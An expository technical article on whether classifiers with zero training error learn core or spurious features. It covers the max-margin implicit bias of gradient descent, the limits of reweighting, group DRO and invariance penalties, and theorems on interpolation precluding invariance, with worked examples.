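# Can classifiers that fit their training data perfectly learn invariant rather than spurious features?

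## Zero training error, core features and spurious features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to a photograph. Developers train one by adjusting its numerical parameters until its answers match the labels of a set of example photographs. Suppose every camel in the set stands on sand and every cow on grass, as in an example from *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021). A classifier that checks only for grass would label every training photograph correctly, but it would mislabel a cow on a beach as a camel.

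The shape of the animal is a core feature because its relation to the label is the same wherever the photograph comes from. The ground is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training set but loses or reverses that correlation in another environment. Environments are data distributions that share the core relation but differ in the spurious one. A classifier with enough parameters can fit its training set perfectly using either feature or a mixture of the two. Researchers have used proofs in simple linear models and experiments with image networks to study which solution training selects and whether changing the training procedure can move it toward the core feature.

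The failure is easy to find in practice. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) submitted photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. A cow on an Alpine pasture received the tag "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five most confident tags included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which take a photograph when they detect an animal's heat or movement. The cameras are fixed, so the background at each site hardly changes. A network trained on photographs from ten sites mislabelled 19.06% of new photographs from those sites and 41.04% of photographs from nine other sites in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

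It is harder to say how much of this increase in error comes from the background. When Beery and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animal, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, which is still more than double. The remaining gap could come from differences in lighting or from scenery left in the rectangular crop. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP may recognize a water ouzel by the surrounding water, but it may also mistake a jaguar for a cheetah while attending to the animal itself. A fall in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model relies on the background. Theorists avoid this problem by using artificial data whose core and spurious features they specify in advance.

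### Why the training data leave the choice open

Most of the theory concerns linear classifiers. An input x is a list of d numbers, the classifier is a list w of d weights, and the predicted label, +1 or −1, is the sign of the weighted sum ⟨w,x⟩. The points where this sum is zero form a hyperplane, with one predicted label on each side. A classifier interpolates if it classifies every training example correctly. For a linear classifier, this means y⟨w,x⟩ > 0 for every training input x with label y. A linear classifier that interpolates is called a separator.

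The signed distance from a point x to the hyperplane is y⟨w,x⟩/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. It is positive if the point lies on the correct side. The margin is the smallest signed distance over the training set, and the normalized margin is the margin divided by the typical length of a data point. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes neither the predicted labels nor the margin. One can therefore find the max-margin classifier, the separator with the largest margin, by finding the shortest w that satisfies y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1 at every training point.

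A model is overparameterized if it has enough parameters to interpolate. A linear classifier can interpolate N training points in d dimensions if N ≤ d and no point is a weighted sum of the others. The N equations ⟨w,x_i⟩ = y_i, in d unknowns, then have a solution whatever the labels are, so a separator exists even for random labels. When N ≤ d, points with continuous random noise in every coordinate are linearly independent with probability 1, though this argument is weaker for real data, which can lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. The condition N ≤ d is also usually stricter than necessary, because in high dimension almost every labelling of randomly placed points is separable as long as N stays clearly below 2d.

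There are infinitely many separators, and they can differ completely in the features they use. The right-hand side of each equation could be any number with the same sign as y_i, and each choice yields another solution. If d exceeds N, one can also add to w any vector perpendicular to all the training points without changing any training prediction.

A small example shows that a classifier can reach zero training error with either core or spurious features. Each photograph is described by three numbers (animal shape, ground, lens flare), multiplied by the label so that a positive weighted sum always means a correct answer. Ordinary photographs, cows on grass and camels on sand, become (1, 1, 0). The training set also contains one cow on sand whose photograph happens to have a flare: (1, −1, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) use only the shape and give every training photograph a sum of 1. The weights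 (0, 1, 1) give the same sums, so both classifiers have zero training error, but the second ignores the shape, classifies by the ground and gets the exceptional cow right through its flare. Fitting a training point through its own noise in this way is memorization, and it doesn't help on any other point. For a new cow on sand without a flare, (1, −1, 0), the first classifier gives 1 and the second gives −1, a wrong answer.

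### A Gaussian model with one spurious direction

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, studied a model that makes the distinction exact. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input is

x = y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian, with variance σ² in each coordinate. The vector μ_c is the core direction and μ_s, perpendicular to it, is the spurious one. The number θ, between −1 and 1, specifies the environment. At θ = 1 the spurious part agrees with the label, at θ = 0 it carries no information, and at θ = −1 it points the wrong way. All environments share μ_c, μ_s and σ.

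The error of a linear classifier follows in a few lines. Multiply the weighted sum by the label:

y⟨w,x⟩ = ⟨w,μ_c⟩ + θ⟨w,μ_s⟩ + y⟨w,noise⟩.

The first two terms are constants. The last is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, since a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian and the factor y only flips a symmetric distribution. The classifier errs when the total is negative, that is, when the noise term falls below minus the sum of the constants. The probability of this is

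error at θ = Q( (⟨w,μ_c⟩ + θ⟨w,μ_s⟩) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. Since Q decreases, a larger argument means a smaller error.

The environment enters only through θ⟨w,μ_s⟩. An invariant classifier, one whose output does not depend on the spurious feature, must therefore have ⟨w,μ_s⟩ = 0, so its weights are perpendicular to the spurious direction. Wald and colleagues point out that several fairness and robustness criteria, including equalized odds (equal error rates across groups for each label), reduce to this condition in the model.

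Robust error is the highest error over all θ from −1 to 1. The worst θ is whichever endpoint opposes the sign of ⟨w,μ_s⟩, so

robust error = Q( (⟨w,μ_c⟩ − |⟨w,μ_s⟩|) / (σ‖w‖) ).

Here, weight of either sign on the spurious direction increases the robust error, which is smallest at w = μ_c. Once |⟨w,μ_s⟩| reaches ⟨w,μ_c⟩, the robust error is at least one half, no better than guessing.

For a sense of scale, give μ_c length 1 and μ_s length 2, the lengths that Wald and colleagues use in their simulations, and set σ = 1. The formula then gives these errors for two classifiers:

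| Weights | θ = 1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_c (invariant) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| μ_c + μ_s | 1.3% | 32.7% | 91.0% |

The second classifier is the best possible one at θ = 1. Someone who trains and tests only in that environment has good reason to prefer it and will see no sign of its 91% error at θ = −1.

Many experiments use groups instead of a continuous θ. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives each example a spurious attribute a, also +1 or −1, and sorts the examples into four groups by label and attribute. The majority groups have a = y and the minority groups have a = −y. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs on artificial backgrounds, the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group error is the highest test error in any group.

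In the artificial data of Sagawa and colleagues, each coordinate of the core features has mean y, and each coordinate of the spurious features has mean a. Setting a = y·θ turns the majority groups into the environment θ = 1 and the minority groups into θ = −1. Their core and spurious features can also have different amounts of noise, whereas the model above has a single σ and varies the lengths of μ_c and μ_s. In the Gaussian model, the worst θ is always an endpoint, so worst-group error equals robust error. With photographs the two can differ, because worst-group error covers only the groups in the test set, while robust error covers every environment in the allowed family.

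Ranking the classifiers by average error can reverse their order. On a test set with 90% majority and 10% minority examples, the classifier μ_c + μ_s from the table gets nine in ten minority examples wrong, but its average error is about 10%, compared with 15.9% for the invariant classifier.

### Which separator gradient descent reaches

If infinitely many separators fit the training data, the training procedure determines which one is learned. Its tendency to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others is called implicit bias because the objective does not specify it. For linear classifiers trained with the most common procedure, this bias is known exactly from theory.

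The procedure is gradient descent on the logistic loss, which assigns each training point the penalty log(1 + exp(−y⟨w,x⟩)) and repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the total. On separable data this total has no minimum. Once w separates the points, doubling w lowers every penalty further, so the weights grow without bound while the loss approaches zero. The predicted labels depend only on the direction w/‖w‖, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. Their theorem holds for every separable dataset and every starting point, provided the step size is below a bound that depends on the data. After t steps the weights have the form

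w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the max-margin classifier and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Late in training, each point's contribution to the gradient has a weight of about exp(−y⟨w,x⟩), so the points with the smallest y⟨w,x⟩ outweigh all others by an ever larger factor. These are the support vectors, the training points nearest to the hyperplane. Each later step adds almost only multiples of the support vectors, each times its label, and the starting value of w stops mattering as w grows. The limiting direction is therefore a combination of these label-multiplied support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which characterizes the max-margin solution.

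In the example with the flare, the max-margin weights are (2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Their margin is about 1.22, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the shape and 0.71 for the one that uses the ground and the flare. Gradient descent therefore tends toward a classifier that mixes all three features. This classifier labels the new cow on sand correctly, with a sum of 1/3, but it is not invariant, because the ground still affects its output. The size of the spurious share depends on the noise and the group sizes.

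In practice, training may stop well short of the limit the theorem describes, because convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t for almost all datasets, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a million steps to a billion raises log t only from about 14 to 21, so the direction can keep changing long after the training error has reached zero. The limit is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, has a different bias, and *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) extends the analysis to steepest descent under other measures of length. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues prove the result only for training a single layer, under restrictive conditions.

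In linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights ends at the shortest w that fits the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the maximum margin plays the same role in classification, selecting one solution from the infinitely many with zero training error.

### Benign overfitting

A separator that fits noise often still predicts well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, define overfitting as benign when the classifier interpolates the training data with high probability and its test error approaches the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. They analysed the max-margin classifier for inputs of the form x = yμ + z, where μ is a single mean direction and z is random noise, and allowed a fixed fraction of the labels to be wrong.

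High dimension makes this possible because independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. A classifier can fit one point's noise, or even its wrong label, with a component of w that barely affects any other point, while the shared direction μ accumulates over the whole sample. For Gaussian noise of comparable size in all directions, and a dimension p well above the square of the number n of examples, Hashimoto and colleagues show that overfitting is benign if μ is much longer than (p/n)^(1/4), but not if μ is of that length or shorter. With 100 examples in a million dimensions, this threshold is of order 10, whereas a typical noise vector has length 1,000, so μ can be long enough for benign overfitting and still be much shorter than the noise in any one example.

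Benign overfitting can be sensitive to small changes in the data distribution. For linear regression, *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) constructs pairs of data distributions whose covariances become indistinguishable by the usual relative measures, although the harm from fitting noise vanishes for one distribution and persists for the other.

In the result of Hashimoto and colleagues, as in the usual definition, the test points come from the same distribution as the training points. This matters a great deal in the Gaussian model, which has their form at θ = 1, with μ = μ_c + μ_s. If both means in the table are made ten times longer, the classifier μ_c + μ_s has almost no error at θ = 1 and almost 100% error at θ = −1.

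Training data from θ = 1 alone could not prevent this, since their distribution depends only on the sum μ_c + μ_s, which can be split into a core and a spurious part in many ways. Learning which part is core requires examples from a second environment, or minority examples. Even these may not be enough for a classifier that interpolates. Wald and colleagues proved that in some settings every rule that separates the data with a positive normalized margin has, with high probability, a robust error of at least one half, although a rule that does not fit all the training points succeeds.

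## Proofs about the largest-margin separator, which favors spurious features

Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends toward the max-margin classifier, so a proof about that classifier describes where a very long training run ends. Sagawa and colleagues gave such a proof for a model with one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. An example with label y and spurious attribute a has the coordinates

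x_core = y + Gaussian noise of variance σ_core²,

x_spu = a + Gaussian noise of variance σ_spu²,

x_noise = m Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance σ_noise²/m each.

Dividing the variance by m keeps the squared length of x_noise near σ_noise², however many coordinates it has. The number of noise coordinates, m, controls how much a classifier can memorize. At m = 0 the classifier has only two weights, and no choice of them fits every training point. When m is much larger than the number n of training points, a classifier can fit all of them by using their noise coordinates.

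Theorem 1 of Sagawa and colleagues puts a lower bound on the worst-group error of the max-margin classifier under these conditions:

- The majority groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples, and there are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core coordinate is noisy: σ_core² ≥ 1.
- The spurious coordinate is nearly noiseless: σ_spu² ≤ 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
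- The noise vectors are not too long: σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600².

For every m above some threshold, which the theorem does not specify, the worst-group error is then at least 2/3 with high probability. With 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, the standard deviation σ_spu can be at most about 0.06, whereas the core coordinate has the wrong sign on at least 15.9% of examples.

The theorem also covers a model without noise coordinates (m = 0). With σ_core² = 1, σ_spu² = 0 and one minority example per 2,000 majority examples, a classifier trained with reweighting has a worst-group error below 1/4 as all groups grow without limit. Reweighting gives the four groups equal total weight, so the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label. The best classifier therefore gives that attribute zero weight and uses only the core coordinate, which results in an error of 15.9% in every group.

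### The cost of memorizing a point

The max-margin classifier is the shortest w with y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1 at every training point, so the proof compares the norms of different separators. If m is so large that the noise vectors of different points are perpendicular, then adding one point's noise vector to w, multiplied by that point's label and by h/σ_noise², raises y⟨w,x⟩ by h at that point and leaves ⟨w,x⟩ unchanged at all the others. Memorizing a point this way increases the squared norm of w by h²/σ_noise², whichever point it is.

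A separator that uses the spurious coordinate and ignores the core one pays this price only for the minority points. Sagawa and colleagues construct one with a spurious weight of 1.3125. Every x_spu in the training set lies within 0.2 of +1 or −1 with probability above 99%, so each majority point reaches at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 without any memorization. A minority point can fall to −1.2 × 1.3125 = −1.575, and raising each one by 2.61 is enough. The squared norm comes to about

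1.72 + 6.8·n_min/σ_noise²,

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear.

A separator that ignores the spurious coordinate has to memorize points in all groups. At least 15.9% of the points have a core coordinate with the wrong sign, and memorization must raise the margin of each by at least 1. The squared norm is therefore at least about 0.159·n/σ_noise². With 2,000 majority examples per minority example, 6.8·n_min is about 0.0034·n, and the condition on σ_noise makes the constant 1.72 negligible. Every core-only separator then has a squared norm more than 40 times that of the spurious-only one.

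The max-margin classifier can also mix the core and spurious coordinates, so comparing separators that use only one of them is not enough. The full proof uses the norm of the spurious-only separator as an upper limit on the max-margin classifier's norm, which means the classifier can memorize very few majority points. At most one in 200 of them can gain more than 0.9 from its noise, so the rest must get at least 0.1 from the core and spurious coordinates together.

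For σ_core = 1, this implies a high error rate on new minority examples. Let c and s be the core and spurious weights, with c positive. The lowest 0.5% of the values of y·x_core lie below 1 − 2.58 = −1.58, so s must exceed 1.58c. On a new minority example, the spurious coordinate counts against the label, so the classifier errs whenever y·x_core is below s/c. This happens with a probability of at least 72%, consistent with the theorem's 2/3.

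### A hundred-point example

The same comparison has an exact solution on a small artificial dataset of 100 training points, with every coordinate multiplied by the label. The spurious coordinate is +1 for 95 majority points and −1 for 5 minority points. The core coordinate is +1 for 80% of each group and −1 for the rest. Each point also has a private coordinate, equal to 1 for that point and 0 for all others, which represents its noise.

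With core weight c and spurious weight s, a point needs a private weight of 1 − c·core − s·spurious to reach a weighted sum of 1. As long as none of these private weights is negative, the smallest squared norm for given c and s is

c² + s² + Σ (1 − c·core − s·spurious)² = 100 − 120c − 180s + 101c² + 101s² + 108cs.

With s = 0 the minimum is 64.4, at c = 0.59. With c = 0 it is 19.8, at s = 0.89. Allowing both weights lowers it only slightly further, to 17.8, at s = 0.80 and c = 0.16. These are the max-margin weights, and they treat the training points as follows:

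| Training points | Number | Sum from core and spurious weights | Private weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, core coordinate +1 | 76 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Majority, core coordinate −1 | 19 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Minority, core coordinate +1 | 4 | −0.64 | 1.64 |
| Minority, core coordinate −1 | 1 | −0.97 | 1.97 |

The five minority points account for 82% of the squared norm. Each new point has its own private coordinate, on which the classifier has no weight, so the third column also gives the results on new data. The classifier labels every new majority point correctly and every new minority point wrongly. Someone choosing by average error would again pick this classifier, because its average error is 5% on data with the same mix of groups, while the best core-only separator has an error of 20% in every group.

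If the core coordinate agrees with the label on the same fraction of each group, the two weights are equal exactly when that fraction is 95%, the share of points on which the spurious coordinate agrees with the label. Above 95%, the core weight is larger, and the separator correctly labels new minority points whose core coordinate is correct. If the core coordinate were always right, the weights would be 0.95 for core and 0.04 for spurious. The weights also depend on the group sizes, and with 50 majority and 50 minority points, the spurious weight would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues saw both effects in their simulations, and the second is the reason for subsampling, which discards majority examples.

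The argument depends on the core feature being noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in real data. A core feature might predict the label very accurately but require a complicated classifier with a large norm, and their theorem does not cover that case.

### Reweighting and group DRO

An obvious remedy is to give the minority points more weight in the loss. In the hundred-point example, a factor of 19 would give the two kinds of group equal total weight. The factor has no effect on the limit, because late in training the logistic loss at a point with weighted sum z = y⟨w,x⟩ is close to exp(−z), and

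19·exp(−z) = exp(−(z − 2.94)).

Multiplying the loss by 19 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.94 from the weighted sum. This shift stays fixed while the weighted sums of all the points grow without bound during training. Divided by the length of w, the shift tends to zero, so the direction of w tends to the same max-margin classifier as it would without reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues note that with L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared norm of w, the reweighted and unweighted solutions also have the same limiting direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. The lower bound of 2/3 therefore applies to both.

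Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, goes further and changes the weights during training to minimize the training loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. At each step it multiplies the weight of group k by exp(ν·L_k), where L_k is the group's current average loss and ν is a positive constant. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1, so groups with a high loss gain influence on the next step. Once the classifier fits every group, however, all the losses approach zero and no group is clearly worst any longer.

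*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses both methods as cases of generalized reweighting. This class contains every procedure that, at each step, assigns a weight to each training example and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. It includes empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the average loss, as well as fixed reweighting and group DRO.

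Their argument is easiest to follow for linear regression with squared loss. The gradient at training point i is a multiple of the input x_i, so every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to w, whatever the example weights are. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination, added to the starting w, fits all the labels. Any procedure in the class whose training error tends to zero must therefore converge to the resulting w, and the example weights affect only the path it takes. Zhai and colleagues also proved that the training error tends to zero if each example's weight converges to a positive value and the step size is small enough.

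They illustrated the result with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 weights. Ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same weights. The group weights in group DRO also settled during the run, as the convergence theorem requires.

For classification with the logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the limit is the max-margin classifier if the inputs are linearly independent, the training loss tends to zero, the direction of w converges, and no example's weight tends to zero. The conditions on the loss and the direction hold if the example weights converge to positive values and the step size is small enough. These results don't cover procedures that let some weights reach zero. Subsampling is one such procedure, since it sets some weights to zero from the start, and it removes training points that determine the max-margin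 classifier.

The results extend in part to neural networks. In a fully connected network with very wide layers, training with squared loss moves each weight so little that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Zhai and colleagues showed that generalized reweighting and ordinary training from the same starting point give almost the same prediction on any test input with norm at most 1. The gap shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. This argument fails for the logistic loss without regularization, because the weights grow without bound and the linear approximation no longer holds.

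L2 regularization keeps the model's weights finite and makes the solution depend on the example weights, but a weak penalty changes little, and a strong one can keep the model from fitting the training data perfectly. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the final training error is below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training without regularization by at most a constant times √ε, apart from the gap due to finite width. With the logistic loss, a regularized network that fits the training set almost perfectly predicts the same labels as the max-margin classifier of the linear approximation, except close to that classifier's boundary. On the six digits, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, they reached different solutions, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

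These theorems describe the end of training, which gradient descent approaches slowly. The weighted sums grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, so a shift of 2.94 still matters after a million steps, and reweighting can still affect a classifier that already has zero training error. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they point to benchmarks on which the methods did not beat ordinary training even with early stopping. Their theorems cannot explain those results, because the theorems assume training without early stopping.

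### Penalties for invariance

Reweighting changes how much each example counts. Other methods compare the training environments directly and add a penalty to the loss when the classifier treats them differently. Four common ones are:

- IRMv1, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), penalizes a classifier if multiplying its output by some number would lower the loss in one of the environments. The penalty is Σ_e (d/dv L_e(v·w))², evaluated at v = 1, where L_e is the average loss in environment e.
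- VREx, or variance risk extrapolation, penalizes the variance of the average losses L_e across environments.
- MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, penalizes differences between the distributions of a model's features in different environments. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and compares the average similarity within environments with that between them.
- CORAL, or correlation alignment, penalizes differences between the covariance matrices of those features.

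With unlimited data, criteria such as VREx and matching the distribution of outputs within each label can identify the invariant classifier in the Gaussian model. Wald and colleagues show that both criteria require ⟨w,μ_s⟩ = 0 in this model.

A separator can meet the same criteria on its training set by memorizing. In the hundred-point example, the majority and minority points can serve as two environments. All the private weights in the table are positive, so the max-margin classifier gives every training point a weighted sum of 1. The average loss is therefore equal in the two environments, so the VREx penalty is zero. The outputs are also identical within each label, so MMD and CORAL penalties on those outputs are zero. Yet the classifier gets every new majority point right and every new minority point wrong.

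The IRMv1 penalty is positive at any finite scale, since making w longer would lower the loss further. Wald and colleagues analysed its limit in Claim 1 of their appendix. They minimize

average loss + λ₁·(IRMv1 penalty) + λ₂·‖w‖²

on data that a linear classifier can separate, and let λ₂ tend to zero while λ₁ stays fixed. For losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, they proved that every limiting direction of w is a max-margin classifier on the pooled training data. The claim does not assume Gaussian data and allows any number of environments.

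Their proof first shows that w must grow without bound, as it does in ordinary training. When the weighted sum z at every training point goes to infinity, the loss approaches zero, and so does the IRMv1 penalty, because it contains terms of the form z·exp(−z). As λ₂ shrinks, a long w adds little to the objective, so the minimum of the whole objective tends to zero, and w can reach values that low only by growing without bound.

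At a large length t, a direction with margin γ has a loss of order exp(−tγ) and an IRMv1 penalty of order (tγ·exp(−tγ))², since the points nearest the hyperplane dominate both. Of two directions with different margins, the one with the larger margin therefore has both the smaller loss and the smaller penalty when t is large enough. A direction with less than the maximum margin cannot be a limit, because replacing it with a max-margin direction of the same length would lower the objective.

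In the hundred-point example, the best core-only separator has a margin of 0.125, while the max-margin classifier's is 0.237. When both weight vectors have length 100, the core-only separator's loss is more than 70,000 times the max-margin classifier's, and its IRMv1 penalty is more than a billion times as large. The penalty is meant to encourage invariance, but here it strengthens the preference for the max-margin classifier, which fails on every new minority point.

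Claim 1 is about exact minimizers, which gradient descent may not find because the IRMv1 penalty is not convex. In simulations by Wald and colleagues, VREx and unregularized IRMv1 both came very close to the max-margin classifier. They expect a similar proof to work for VREx but do not give one. CORAL and MMD separated the training data and had poor robust accuracy in high dimension without maximizing the margin, so a theorem about the max-margin classifier cannot explain their poor accuracy.

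### Geometric and statistical skews

In the examples so far, the core feature misleads on some training points. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) studies easier tasks, in which the core features alone can separate the data. It finds that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent can still rely on the spurious feature, and attributes this to two properties of the training data, geometric skew and statistical skew.

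The geometric skew arises because a classifier usually needs a larger norm to fit more points. Suppose, as a rough model, that fitting n points through the core features with a weighted sum of 1 takes a squared norm of K·n. A classifier could instead put a weight of 1 on a spurious coordinate equal to +1 for majority points and −1 for minority points. This coordinate alone gives each majority point a sum of 1, but it gives each of the n_min minority points −1, so the core features must contribute 2 on those points. Doubling a weight vector quadruples its squared norm, so the total is 1 + 4K·n_min, provided that the added core weights do not push majority points below 1. When minority points make up 5% of the data, this is about a fifth of K·n. The preference for a small norm can therefore favor the spurious feature even if the core features are never wrong.

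The statistical skew can affect training even when the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Suppose the core coordinate, multiplied by the label, is always 1, and the spurious coordinate is 1 for 95% of the points and −1 for 5%. The max-margin weights are then 1 for core and 0 for spurious. Gradient descent still increases the spurious weight s at first, because most points benefit from it. With the exponential loss and very small steps, the weights change at the rates

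ds/dt = exp(−c)·(0.95·exp(−s) − 0.05·exp(s)),

dc/dt = exp(−c)·(0.95·exp(−s) + 0.05·exp(s)).

The spurious weight stops growing when the two terms in the first equation are equal, at s = ½·log 19 = 1.47. The core weight keeps growing, approximately as log(0.44t). At t = 1,000,000 the core weight is about 13, so the spurious weight is 11% as large, and at t = 1,000,000,000 it is still about 7% as large. The remaining spurious weight can matter if the spurious coordinate takes much larger values in a new environment.

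Reweighting removes this second effect. With equal total weight on the two groups, the terms in the first equation are equal at s = 0, and a classifier that starts with no weight on the spurious feature never acquires any. Reweighting does not remove the geometric skew in the limit, because that skew is a property of the max-margin classifier. The theorems of Zhai and colleagues are therefore compatible with reweighting helping on some datasets, even late in training.

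### Exact results for regression

The results above mostly identify the classifier that training converges to, but they rarely quantify how strongly it depends on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculated that dependence for linear regression. Their inputs have a core part and a spurious part, each with d Gaussian coordinates. The label is a weighted sum of the core coordinates plus noise. The spurious part correlates with the label only through its correlation with the core part.

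They measure the model's dependence on the spurious part of an input by replacing the core part with that of an unrelated example, much like replacing the boat in a photograph with a truck and keeping the blue background. They then compute C, the covariance between the model's output on the altered input and the original label. C is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

Without regularization, and with at least as many training examples as the 2d coordinates, least squares gives the true weights plus an error caused only by label noise. The expected value of C over that noise is zero. Adding a ridge penalty λ‖w‖² changes that expected value. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, when n and d are both large and of comparable size, C is close to a fixed value that depends on the data's covariance and on an effective penalty τ, which increases with λ.

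Their formula becomes simple if each core coordinate has variance 1 and correlation α with a spurious partner of variance 1, and all the pairs are independent. It then reduces to

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²).

The value is zero at τ = 0, rises to a maximum at τ = √(1 − α²), and falls back toward zero as the penalty grows and shrinks all the weights. For α = 0.9, the maximum is about 0.28, at τ = 0.44, and the value falls to 0.07 at τ = 10. A moderate ridge penalty produces spurious dependence because splitting the prediction between two correlated coordinates allows a shorter weight vector than using one coordinate alone.

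The penalty λ that gives the lowest test error in the training environment can therefore make the model rely on the spurious part. If the core coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are enough examples per coordinate, Bombari and Mondelli proved that this λ lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing. They also altered the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks so that a few dominant patterns explained less of the backgrounds' variation. The more they did so, the smaller C became, which supports the common view that models pick up simple spurious features more readily.

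Zero spurious dependence without a penalty may seem to contradict the results on separators. The difference is that a linear regression with n > 2d cannot generally fit noisy labels exactly. For an overparameterized model, Bombari and Mondelli used random features: they multiply the input by a fixed random matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each result and train only the final layer of p weights. When p is much larger than n, this model behaves on new inputs like linear regression with a ridge penalty of

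λ̃ = 2d·μ̃²/(μ₁²·n) + 2d·λ/(μ₁²·p),

where μ₁ measures the linear part of the nonlinear function and μ̃² the size of the rest. The first term remains positive at λ = 0. A random-features model that fits its training data exactly therefore has the spurious dependence of a regularized linear model.

The hundred-point example works the same way. The squared norm of its weights is c² + s² plus the squared private weights, and each private weight is the part of a point's label that the core and spurious coordinates leave unexplained. Minimizing this sum is therefore ridge regression on the two shared coordinates. In the random-features model, the nonlinear part gives each training point a nearly private direction, which absorbs the unexplained part of its label. The final weights fit every training point, but their predictions on new points come almost entirely from the ridge solution.

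Experiments partly agreed with this account. A random-features model with the tanh function had a clearly positive C at λ = 0, while one with an almost linear function had a C near zero, as the formula for λ̃ predicts. A two-layer network with all its weights trained also kept a substantial C with almost no regularization, both on colored digits and on the boats and trucks. The theorem does not apply to that network, because it assumes a fixed random matrix, which cannot learn new features.

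Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, do allow the first layer to learn. They studied a convolutional network trained by gradient descent on data whose noise has a different structure in each class. Memorizing one example's noise can then help the network classify other unusual examples of the same class, which is impossible when the noise vectors are perpendicular, as in the setup of Sagawa and colleagues. Their upper bound on a class's error on these unusual examples rises when other classes gain training examples, and they offer this as an explanation of why subsampling helps minorities. The support is weak because the error need not rise with its upper bound. The result also concerns class sizes, while the groups of Sagawa and colleagues differ in a spurious attribute within each class.

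### Separators with smaller margins

The classification proofs in this section are about the max-margin classifier and do not show whether a rule that accepts a smaller margin could do better. In the hundred-point example, one separator ignores the spurious coordinate and would reduce the error on new minority points from 100% to 20%. Someone who knows which coordinate is spurious can find this separator by setting that weight to zero. In the Gaussian model, the core and spurious directions are unknown, so a learning rule has to infer them from fewer training points than there are dimensions, and the proofs do not show whether any interpolating rule can do this.

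## A proof that covers every interpolating rule

The max-margin classifier can rely heavily on the spurious feature, but a separator with a smaller margin might not. Wald and colleagues examined this possibility in the Gaussian model, where an input is x = y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s + noise. Their Theorem 1 covers every learning rule that separates the training data by at least a margin fixed in advance, including rules that use gradient descent or an invariance penalty.

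The learner receives N1 training examples from an environment with θ1 = 1 and N2 examples from an environment with another value, θ2. It knows which environment each example comes from. Let N = N1 + N2, and let r_c and r_s be the lengths of μ_c and μ_s. The noise has variance σ² in each of d coordinates, so a typical noise vector has length σ√d. A classifier w separates the data with normalized margin γ if

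y⟨w,x⟩ / ‖w‖ > γ·σ√d

at every training point. The theorem has three conditions:

- N1 and N2 are both greater than 65.
- γ is positive and at most 1/(4√N).
- θ2 is greater than −N1γ/√(288·N2).

For any such values, and for any target error ε > 0, Wald and colleagues prove that there are signal lengths r_c and r_s, a noise level σ and a dimension d > N for which the following statements each hold with a probability of at least 99%:

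1. Invariance is attainable. A two-phase algorithm, which does not have to fit every training point, learns a classifier with a robust error below ε.
2. Interpolation is attainable. The average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the data with a normalized margin above 1/(4√N).
3. Interpolation precludes invariance. If μ_c and μ_s point in random perpendicular directions, any classifier that a rule learns from the data and that separates them with normalized margin γ has a robust error of at least 1/2.

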